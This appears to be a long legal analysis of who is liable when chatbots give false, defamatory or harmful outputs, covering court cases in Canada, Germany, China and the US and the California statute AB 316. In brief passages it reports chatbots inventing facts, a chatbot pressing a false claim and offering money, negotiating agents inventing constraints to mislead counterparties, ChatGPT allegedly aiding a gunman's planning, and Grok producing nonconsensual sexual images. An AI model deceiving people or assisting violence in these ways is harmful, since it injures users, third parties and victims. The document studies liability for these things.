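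A company does not automatically have to pay when a chatbot's statement is legally attributed to it, because the claimant may also have to prove carelessness or loss.

### The airline's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that Air Canada offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and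 did not pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The well-known claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's summary of what the airline's position implied. He called it a remarkable submission. He considered the chatbot part of the website, and said it made no difference whether a customer got the information from a static page or from the chatbot.

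Rivers then had to consider fault, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. It could not say why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or have to check one against the other. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

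The decision is a weak precedent because a small claims tribunal does not bind other courts and Air Canada offered little defence. An employee represented the airline, which did not say what kind of chatbot it used and relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers held only that the airline had not proved a contractual defence, so a company that submits its terms might do better. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer.

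### The clinic's specialists

A stronger test came from Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two directors work there as doctors under the public names Dr Rick and Dr Nick; DLA Piper (2026) describes them as social media personalities with their own reality show. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the clinic's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments, titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training.

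A consumer association wrote to the clinic demanding a signed promise to stop, with a penalty for any breach. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once and had it changed. The model was now instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), and a filter removed that word from finished answers. The clinic admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical slip, but refused to sign. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, threatening a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach (file number 4 UKl 3/25).

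German unfair competition law forbids misleading commercial conduct, including false claims about a business's qualifications. The clinic argued that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the association that sued. It said the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided any answer. It added that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error.

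The judges replied that a business can act through technical means. They relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice ruling about a program that generated contracts from customers' entries. That court had treated generating the contracts as an act of the company offering the program. The judges acknowledged that the older program assembled text blocks written by people, which the chatbot may not have done, but no person had taken part in producing an individual contract either. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, reduces the test to two conditions: the company is responsible for the tool and can exert enough influence over it. The clinic had easily fixed the chatbot, which the judges considered proof of its influence.

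The clinic also said that a consultancy, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's texts, none of which gave the directors a specialist title. It asked for the lenient rule for businesses such as online marketplaces, which are liable for their sellers' infringements only if they neglected reasonable checks. The judges refused because that rule applies only when an independent third party commits the infringement, whereas the chatbot was the clinic's own tool and Curia had worked on the clinic's instructions. Section 8(2) of the Unfair Competition Act makes a business liable for infringements by its employees and by the people it commissions, so outsourcing the work did not relieve the clinic of liability.

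Section 8(2) fits a contractor that builds a chatbot to order better than it fits the company that trained the language model, which may not know about the clinic. But a deployer would probably lose on that point too, because the main test concerns the deployer's own influence over the tool.

The judges also rejected the autocomplete ruling, on which Google had relied in Munich, because German courts no longer apply the interferer categories to unfair competition. They added that the clinic would have lost even if it had only owed a duty to check. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially after years of press coverage of botched procedures, and the clinic itself had advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. So before launching the chatbot, it should have expected the question and that the chatbot might answer it falsely.

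The judges' reliance on the repair is open to criticism, because the clinic's ability to stop an error it knew about is weak evidence that it could have prevented errors nobody had yet noticed. American federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, though they may accept it to show that a defendant controlled the thing it repaired, which is close to how the Hamm judges first used it. The repair was also crude, since a chatbot that cannot display the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) cannot use that title even for doctors who hold it.

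Finally, the clinic argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The judges knew of no general habit of checking. They thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

The court did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, because the questions in this case were neutral. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal issues about attribution were new. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

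If the Hamm reasoning survives, it could help Dr Osei. She runs a rival practice, and the same German statute forbids a business to spread damaging factual claims about a competitor unless it can prove them. If the assistant's words count as the clinic's conduct, she could seek an order against the clinic without proving fault. The judges' fallback reasoning would help her less, because a clinic can more easily foresee questions about its own doctors than an invented story about another practice's.

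### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A chatbot can also make an offer, which the company may not have to honour even if it is responsible for the chatbot's other statements. In June 2025 a Chinese man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan. The app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After he pasted admissions information from the college's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The main account, Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), reprints a report from the newspaper of China's courts.

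The court held that the offer did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate any such offer and had never indicated it would be bound by the model's output. The judges also thought neither common opinion nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

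This last reason is persuasive. The argument about legal personality would apply equally to an airline's booking system, which is not a person either, yet the airline still has to honour the tickets the system issues. For decades, American statutes have recognised "electronic agents", programs that can form a contract for their owner without human review.

Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court treated the app as a service and not a product, so he had to prove fault. It found that the company had displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) later reported that the chat screen notice read "for reference only, please check carefully". The court also found that the company had used retrieval and other methods that are standard in the industry. Liang said he had missed the chance to apply but offered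 no evidence, and the court did not believe the answer had affected his decision.

Neither side appealed. The court announced the result on 29 December 2025, but had not released the judgment by February, when two lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons wrote CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Their summary shows that the company's victory was limited. The court would hold services in healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship to higher technical standards. Liang had also claimed a purely financial loss, and the court would call conduct that caused such a loss unlawful only if it breached a duty. Chinese law gives reputation stronger protection, as a personality right, so Dr Osei would start from a better position than Liang, though she would still need to prove fault.

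### What the company put the chatbot there to do

| Ruling | Subject of the false answer | Claimant | Fault | Did warnings or public awareness help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The airline's own refund rule | A customer who lost money | Required and found | No; a link to the right page was not enough |
| Hamm | The clinic's own doctors | A consumer association | Not required | No |
| Hangzhou | A college unconnected with the company | A user with no proven loss | Required, not found | Yes |

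DLA Piper considers *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbots as to static content. That approach works well when the business already knows the facts and has installed the chatbot to pass them on. The developer in Hangzhou knew nothing about a campus in Yunnan, and its app had to answer questions on every subject. Dr Osei's case falls between the two. A clinic's assistant should be able to discuss the clinic's own doctors reliably, but the clinic has no particular knowledge of hers.

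Promises fall under a further rule, from agency law. If a receptionist offers a customer a small refund, her employer usually has to pay it, even if it had privately told her not to offer one. She has apparent authority, which arises when a company's own behaviour leads outsiders to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. Her offer of a free house would not be binding, because no customer could reasonably believe she was allowed to make it. By the same test, a shop that uses a chatbot to handle returns will probably have to honour an ordinary refund the chatbot offers. Forbidding refunds in the system prompt won't protect the shop, because the customer cannot see the prompt.

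Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, build on this rule by arguing that a company should bear more of the risk the more freedom it gives an AI agent, because it chose to delegate and knows the system better than the people who deal with it. Nay also heads the company behind Delaware's proposed AIC. In one of their experiments, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. If this is typical, a company that lets an agent negotiate should expect it to mislead the other side, and agency law generally holds a principal responsible for misrepresentations within the agent's authority. But the negotiations were simulated, and the AI coding tool Claude Code designed and ran the experiments with little steering from Gervais and Nay.

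### California's ban on blaming the machine

Air Canada and Aesthetify both argued in substance that the chatbot had acted by itself. California now forbids that defence by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the measure, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of an earlier version, lists the state's federation of labour unions among the supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

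AB 316 creates no new liability. A defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In California the clinic could not argue that it isn't responsible because the assistant made up the story about Dr Osei by itself. It could still argue that it had tested the assistant with hundreds of questions and that no reasonable clinic would have expected this answer.

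The autonomy and foreseeability arguments overlap a good deal, because people call a system autonomous mainly because its maker cannot predict what it will do. If judges admit all evidence of unpredictability on foreseeability, AB 316 will change few results. OpenAI did not need to win *Walters* with the autonomy argument that the statute forbids. The statute would matter more against a company that argues its chatbot is an independent actor whose decision breaks the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

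### How careful the company must be

If a human receptionist at the clinic had invented the story about Dr Osei's licence, she would have been at fault, and the clinic would have had to pay as her employer even if it had chosen and trained her well. With a chatbot, there is no careless employee, so Dr Osei has to show that the clinic or the developer itself did something wrong, and Walters lost partly because he could not.

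Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that nobody should owe less care because they have used an AI agent in place of a human one. Since a program has no intentions, they would judge its use by objective standards, which ask what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking. The people and companies that design, train and deploy the program would have to meet those standards.

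Under one proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires a human defendant to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people behind the program had acted reasonably. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee, a company that uses AI for the job would have to meet the same high standard.

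The change would matter most to public figures. Starbuck now has to prove actual malice, but under this proposal he would only have to prove that Google was unreasonable in designing its AI or handling his complaints. Ayres and Balkin would require developers to choose their training data carefully, filter and test for defamatory output, and keep correcting the system, and a warning would not excuse a careless design.

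They reason that the law forgives some careless speech because fear of punishment would silence people who have something valuable to say. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court relied on that fear when it required states to prove a guilty state of mind before punishing someone for making threats. An AI program cannot be afraid, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

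The threat of lawsuits can deter the company behind a chatbot. A developer that expects a negligence suit from every politician can train its model to refuse questions about politicians, and users would lose the true answers along with the false ones. The actual malice rule protects newspaper companies, which have no feelings, just as chatbots have none. Ayres and Balkin reply that libel law does not excuse a malicious falsehood merely because readers might want to see it. That is correct, but it shows only that readers' interests do not override the actual malice rule, not that a stricter negligence rule would serve readers equally well.

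Ayres and Balkin's proposal is also in tension with its own aim, which is to stop businesses from gaining when they replace human agents with AI ones. For defamation, they compare the model to a defective product and say that courts should not judge it as they would a journalist. If the clinic and the developer had both been careful and the assistant had still invented the story, Dr Osei would recover nothing, although she would have recovered from an equally careful clinic whose receptionist had invented it. Fixing this would mean holding the clinic liable whenever the same words from an employee would have been careless, which is close to strict liability.

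Gervais and Nay raise a more theoretical objection, citing Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that an AI system cannot have intentions, so responsibility must always trace back to a human. They think the law constructs intentions, as it does for corporations, more often than this view assumes. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Ayres and Balkin also propose ascribing intentions to programs. Under both accounts, a human or a company ends up responsible.

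The practical difference is that Gervais and Nay would let a court treat a system's behaviour as evidence of purpose. In their other experiment, they deliberately created failures for an AI agent in fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched goals. Such evidence could matter if an agent had misled somebody to close a sale. It has little bearing on the hallucination about Dr Osei's licence, which served no goal that anyone had set.

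### Contracts between the deployer and the developer

Dr Osei can sue both the clinic and the developer. Attributing the answer to the clinic does not release a developer whose training made that answer likely, and under AB 316 each company could argue in court that the other was at fault. The two will normally have signed a contract setting out which of them ultimately pays.

The clinic will look first for a warranty, a promise about the quality of the model. Developers rarely promise accuracy and usually supply their models "as is". Next it will look for an indemnity, a promise by one party to pay when an outsider sues the other. A liability cap then limits what the developer owes. In the terms they offered business customers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to promise accurate outputs and limited their liability to roughly the previous twelve months' fees. Both also promised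 to defend customers against claims that outputs infringed intellectual property, but that promise would not cover a libel claim.

Suppose the clinic pays the developer $300 a month and a court awards Dr Osei $200,000 against the clinic. Even if the clinic could prove that the developer had broken the contract, a cap of twelve months' fees would let it recover only $3,600. The clinic or its insurer would have to pay the remaining $196,400, regardless of which company's choices had contributed more to the false answer. A large deployer, such as a bank, may be able to negotiate a higher cap or a wider indemnity, which also affects each side's incentive to be careful.

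Usage policies help the developer. They list what customers must not do with the model and may require safeguards, such as telling people they are talking to an AI or having a professional review medical advice. If the clinic breaks such a rule, the developer can cut off its access and may be able to claim its own losses from the clinic. Dr Osei could also use the policy as evidence. If the developer had warned customers that the model sometimes invents facts about named people, the clinic could hardly say it had no reason to expect this.

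None of these terms limits what Dr Osei can claim, because a contract binds only the parties to it. She has not accepted the developer's cap, and an arbitration clause between the clinic and the developer covers only their dispute. If the clinic's website made the visitor accept terms before he used the assistant, those terms might limit his claims, as Air Canada hoped its terms would limit Moffatt's, but they would not limit Dr Osei's.

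Curia's contract with Aesthetify was also irrelevant to the Hamm court's order. If Curia had promised that the chatbot would give only accurate answers, Aesthetify could try to recover its costs from Curia but would still have to obey the order.

### Open-weight models

The clinic might not have a developer to turn to. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anybody can download and run a copy on their own computers. The developer may not know that the clinic exists. It cannot see the system prompt or the conversations, add a filter to the clinic's copy, or withdraw that copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight developers use, provides the model without warranties and excludes most liability for damage.

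The chatbot's answers are easier to attribute to the clinic when it runs the model itself, because under the Hamm test it has more influence over them than a customer who rents access from a developer. The clinic also holds the prompt, the settings and any logs, so Dr Osei's lawyer would ask it for nearly all the evidence about that conversation. If she complained, the clinic could block the false claim as Volokh proposes. The developer could only try to improve its next release, which the clinic might never install.

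The developer's remaining responsibility concerns what it did before publication. Ayres and Balkin point out that one company may pretrain a model, another fine-tune it and a third offer it to the public, and they would fit each company's duty to its role. The duties they propose to choose training data carefully and test the model make sense for a developer that then gives the model away, but the duty to keep updating it does not, at least for copies already in other hands. They would also make designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, which is a heavy burden on an open-weight developer because it can easily foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards but cannot prevent it.

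A company between the developer and the clinic may take on much of the responsibility. If a software firm fine-tunes the model on clinics' websites and trains it to answer every question, it makes an invented answer about Dr Osei more likely. AB 316 covers this firm as one that "modified" the system. Under EU product law, a company that substantially modifies a model can become its manufacturer, while the original developer may remain liable as the maker of a component. The clinic would still be responsible to Dr Osei for its own choices, including choosing that firm's model over a more cautious one.

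Attribution fails when nobody can find the deployer. In a paper abstract carried in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may operate with no identifiable human in that position. She concludes that granting AI systems personhood would not solve the problem, and that the law should concentrate on enforcement. If an anonymous account ran a downloaded model and posted accusations about doctors, Dr Osei could do little except ask the website hosting the posts to remove them or reveal who opened the account.

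## When the user is treated as responsible

The visitor to the clinic's website only asked whether he could see Dr Osei, so nobody would blame him for the answer. Other users set out to get a shocking answer, pass it on, or use it to hurt somebody. A company sued over such an answer will usually blame the user. Whether that helps the company depends on what the user did and who else saw the output.

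### The target asks about herself

Suppose Dr Osei types her own name into the clinic's assistant and reads that she lost her licence. If she is the only person who sees the answer, she has no defamation claim over it.

She can't usually fix this by telling people about the answer, because then she is the one spreading it. Some American states make an exception for people who have no real choice but to repeat the statement. In 1986 Minnesota's highest court let dismissed employees sue over an accusation that they had to repeat to prospective employers. Dr Osei might try that argument if a hospital required her to disclose every allegation against her, but it would be unlikely to succeed for an answer she found by testing a chatbot.

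The answer is still worth keeping. It is some evidence that patients have read the same accusation, and if she attaches it to a complaint, the clinic could no longer say it knew nothing. European data protection law may give her a claim even if no one else read the answer, because the law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons.

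### The user provokes the answer

Google has argued that Starbuck got his outputs by misusing developer tools. These tools let programmers test a model directly, choosing the version and writing their own instructions, often without the safeguards of the public product. The argument combines two claims, and Google would need different evidence for each.

Starbuck, or somebody working for him, may have typed the prompts. If they did so for all 22 outputs, no outsider read them and he has no claim. Adams inferred at the motion stage that other people had read them, so Google would now have to show from its records which accounts received the outputs.

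The other claim is that the prompts caused the falsehoods. To support it, Google would have to produce the prompts and settings and show that ordinary questions in the public product don't lead to the same accusations. A few harmless replies would prove little, because if one answer in fifty contains a false criminal accusation against a man, twenty test questions will miss the problem about two times in three. At that rate, about twenty of every thousand people who ask about him will read the accusation.

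American law also has a defence of consent, which covers people who invite others to defame them. But according to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, a target who honestly investigates what is being said does not excuse the defamer for repeating it. Asking a chatbot what Starbuck has been accused of looks like an investigation, but telling it to make up crimes for him does not. This distinction seems sensible because Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal depends on people checking what chatbots say about them. But if every test counted as publication, anyone could create grounds for a lawsuit by asking a hundred times.

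Even if Google's terms forbid this kind of testing, a tester's breach does not excuse Google for what it shows to strangers, though the tester may be liable to Google. The terms may not even bind the tester. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes an August 2026 ruling that a Grok user had not accepted xAI's terms, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave conspicuous enough notice of them.

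German courts have left more room for the defence. The Munich copyright ruling made an exception for provoked outputs, and the Hamm court left open whether a loaded question shifts responsibility to the user. Someone might ask the clinic's assistant, "Why did Dr Osei lose her licence?" The user has supplied the accusation, but if the assistant answers with a date and a disciplinary hearing, it has confirmed the accusation and invented the details. A careful system would have replied that it had no record of this, so a loaded question by itself seems a poor excuse.

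The company's legal position is much stronger when the user knows the answer is invented because he demanded an invention. He doesn't come to believe anything false about Dr Osei, and on the reasoning in *Walters* no reasonable reader in his position would take the text as fact. The legal risk arises if he shows it to somebody else.

### The user repeats the answer

People are legally responsible for the libels they repeat, including those they copy from a chatbot. If Riehl had published ChatGPT's story about Walters on AmmoLand after learning that it was false, Walters would have had a strong case against him, even as a public figure. According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, fault may be easier to prove against such users than against companies, because there is a record of what they asked, what they received and what they did next.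 The firm advises clients to verify any factual claim independently before publishing it, and to keep a record of having done so.

A company does not escape liability just because someone repeated what its chatbot said. Under the Restatement, the original publisher is also liable for repetition that it authorised, intended or had reason to expect. A company can argue that it told users to check the answers first. That argument has some force when the user is a journalist, whose job is to check, but less when the chatbot has a button for sharing answers or the subject is one people naturally discuss, such as whether a local doctor still has a licence.

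Suppose the visitor posts the assistant's answer on a neighbourhood forum, where 400 people read it. If the clinic or the developer was at fault, it would owe Dr Osei compensation for losing the visitor's custom. Whether it also owed her compensation for harm caused by the forum post would depend on whether a repost was to be expected.

The visitor might have a defence under Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. The Missouri senators lost that protection only for their own remarks. If the clinic's supplier is the legal author of the sentence about Dr Osei, the visitor who pasted it unchanged can say that it came from another provider. A stronger case that the supplier is the author could therefore strengthen the visitor's immunity. The argument seems untested for chatbots, and it would fail if the visitor's prompt had supplied the accusation.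 It also would not cover a printed leaflet or a remark in a waiting room. Still, Dr Osei has a reason to sue both the supplier and the visitor, since a court might let either of them go.

### The user acts on the answer

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, is accused of the shooting. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued the OpenAI companies and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) quotes chat logs that Florida investigators obtained.

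Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. He told it that he was lonely and depressed, and it advised him to see a therapist. He also asked about earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified his stepmother's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. It also allegedly told him roughly how many victims it takes to get national news coverage and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the shooting, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university and what would happen to the gunman. ChatGPT described the likely public reaction and the legal process, but did not pass the conversation to a person for review.

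In Joshi's view, these conversations taken together would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning an attack. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that were not obviously murderous. That is a fair description of most of the individual answers, many of which a search engine could have supplied, but it does not quite answer Joshi's point about the whole series. To notice such a series, OpenAI would have to look for warning signs across the conversations of all its users. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a screen that wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand will flag about a thousand innocent people for each attacker.

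Causation is also difficult to prove. By Joshi's own account, the shotgun that ChatGPT had explained did not fire, and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun. The attack began just before noon, within the busy hours that ChatGPT had given him, but a student would know that lunchtime is busy without being told. Her better argument is probably that an alarm raised weeks earlier, when he was discussing school shootings, would have led somebody to stop him. She would still have to show that the police would have acted on it.

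Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall each filed a further suit, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports another by Reese Gourley. In September, OpenAI answered one suit by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits. Its main argument, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, is that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product, which matters for claims about defective design.

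American law initially favors OpenAI. People ordinarily have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, and a deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. The main exception applies when the crime is the very danger that made the act careless, as when a locksmith gives a stranger the key to somebody else's flat. The suits therefore depend heavily on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, which is why it stresses what it could not have known. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026.

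Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has been more aggressive. He opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on the theory that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. He said prosecutors would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person, but Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that he also called the possible criminality of a language model "uncharted territory". Because ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors would need to connect the crime to someone at OpenAI who knew about it. The state's civil suit, described in NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, also accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the suit to state court in September because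 the federal court lacked jurisdiction.

Aiding and abetting is a hard claim to bring against a service with many users. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social media companies whose platforms the Islamic State had used, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack at issue. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute and software that treated all content alike, whereas ChatGPT wrote answers specifically for Ikner. But those answers do not show that anyone at OpenAI was consciously helping him.

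OpenAI knew more about another user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 and then killed herself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed calling the police and decided against it. Victims, their families and the province have sued in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's answer that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI cannot easily claim ignorance, so the dispute is over whether its knowledge created a duty. A therapist knows the patient and can judge how serious a threat is, but OpenAI's staff had evidently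 found this user worrying enough to ban.

### Grok's pictures and joint responsibility

Doe's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on 23 January, accuses xAI over pictures in which Grok undressed women and girls. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* reports that from December 2024, premium subscribers to Musk's social network X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit an image, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. Image generation opened to all users a year later. On 2 January, a claimant from South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had made and posted a new picture from it. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January. The claimants' lawyers say Grok had by then spread hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images.

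A user asked for each of these pictures, the system made it, and the platform showed it to everybody. Removing any of the three would have prevented the public harm. The law doesn't require a court to choose one speaker and ignore the other two. A reporter, an editor and a publisher can all be liable for the same libel. The user is plainly guilty, but the company also decided to build a tool that would carry out the request and publish the result.

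The defamation part of the suit is harder because, unlike a privacy claim, it depends on viewers being deceived. According to Quinn Emanuel, the claimants say the images gave the false impression that somebody had really photographed them that way. Anyone who saw the picture under a request to remove the woman's clothes would have known it was altered. The claim is more convincing for copies that circulated without the request, but then the person who copied them shares responsibility.

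In another claimant's case, the platform posted nothing. She learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material, and she alleges that he had used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. Only the user and the system contributed to those images. The criminal case against him does not settle whether xAI should have made them impossible to produce. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports on a separate class action alleging that the company reused abusive outputs to train the model. If that were proved, xAI would have difficulty presenting each picture as one user's misuse.

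No judge has decided who is liable for the images. xAI asked to pause Doe's suit during the related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests in September. In a New York suit over nude Grok pictures, however, a judge declined to halt the transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

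California's attorney general and European regulators also opened investigations into the company, KQED reports, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Changing one system is easier than finding thousands of anonymous users, but that practical advantage in enforcement does not make the users innocent.

When the user and the company are both at fault, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose a jury awards a woman $500,000 and finds the user 80% at fault and the company 20%. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything from the company, which may then try to recover $400,000 from the user. The best objection to this rule is that it can make a company pay for far more than its share of the fault. Under several liability, the company owes her only $100,000, and she cannot collect the other $400,000 if the user has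 no money.

Florida uses several liability for most negligence cases, which would normally limit OpenAI to paying for its own share of the fault. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a man was shot in a Wal-Mart car park, the Florida Supreme Court held that a negligent company cannot reduce its share by assigning fault to a deliberate attacker. The legislature has since changed this rule for property owners. If the old rule still applies to a company like OpenAI, Joshi would need only to prove that its negligence helped to cause the shooting, and Ikner's much greater guilt would not reduce the award.

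### What the prompt logs can show

To divide responsibility between a user and a company, a court needs to know what each contributed, and a log of the conversation is usually the best evidence. The wording of a prompt about Dr Osei could change the case considerably, even if the assistant gave the same answer to every version.

| What the user typed | What it suggests about the accusation |
|---|---|
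| "Can I see Dr Osei?" | The system introduced it |
| "Why did Dr Osei lose her licence?" | The user introduced it; the system confirmed it and added details |
| "You are a great private investigator. What is Dr Osei accused of?" | The user pressed for an accusation; the system invented one |
| "Write a news story saying Dr Osei lost her licence." | The user supplied it; the system did the writing |

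In the last row, the company has a good Section 230 argument because the user supplied the defamatory part. In the other rows, the company bears most of the responsibility. The *Walters* log falls between the first and third rows. Riehl never mentioned Walters or embezzlement, but he kept asking after ChatGPT told him it could not open the document.

A log can also show the model version, the time, whether the system refused and how often the user tried again. It will not show why the user asked, whether they believed the reply, or why the model produced a particular sentence. To find out why the model produced it, a claimant needs the company's other records.

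Both sides in the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on the same logs. The claimants quote them to show what ChatGPT told the killer. OpenAI calls the quotations selective, and says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that after a run of cautious replies she complained about the new version, and that her use then fell by more than 90%. These figures support OpenAI's account of how the system usually behaved, but they do not show what it did when it failed to refuse, and one dangerous answer could matter more than all the refusals. Quoting twenty bad lines from thousands does not show that they were typical, so a jury would need the whole record.

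The company holds that record and may resist releasing it. OpenAI wanted the conversations quoted in the Tumbler Ridge complaints kept secret, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Judge Jacqueline Corley let most of them become public in early December, with small redactions. According to IT之家, she noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Privacy is still a concern, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and a living user who had harmed nobody would have a much stronger claim to it than a dead killer.

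Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with a company. They hold the only copy of what they typed and can delete it before a court asks for it.

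## Chatbots as defective products

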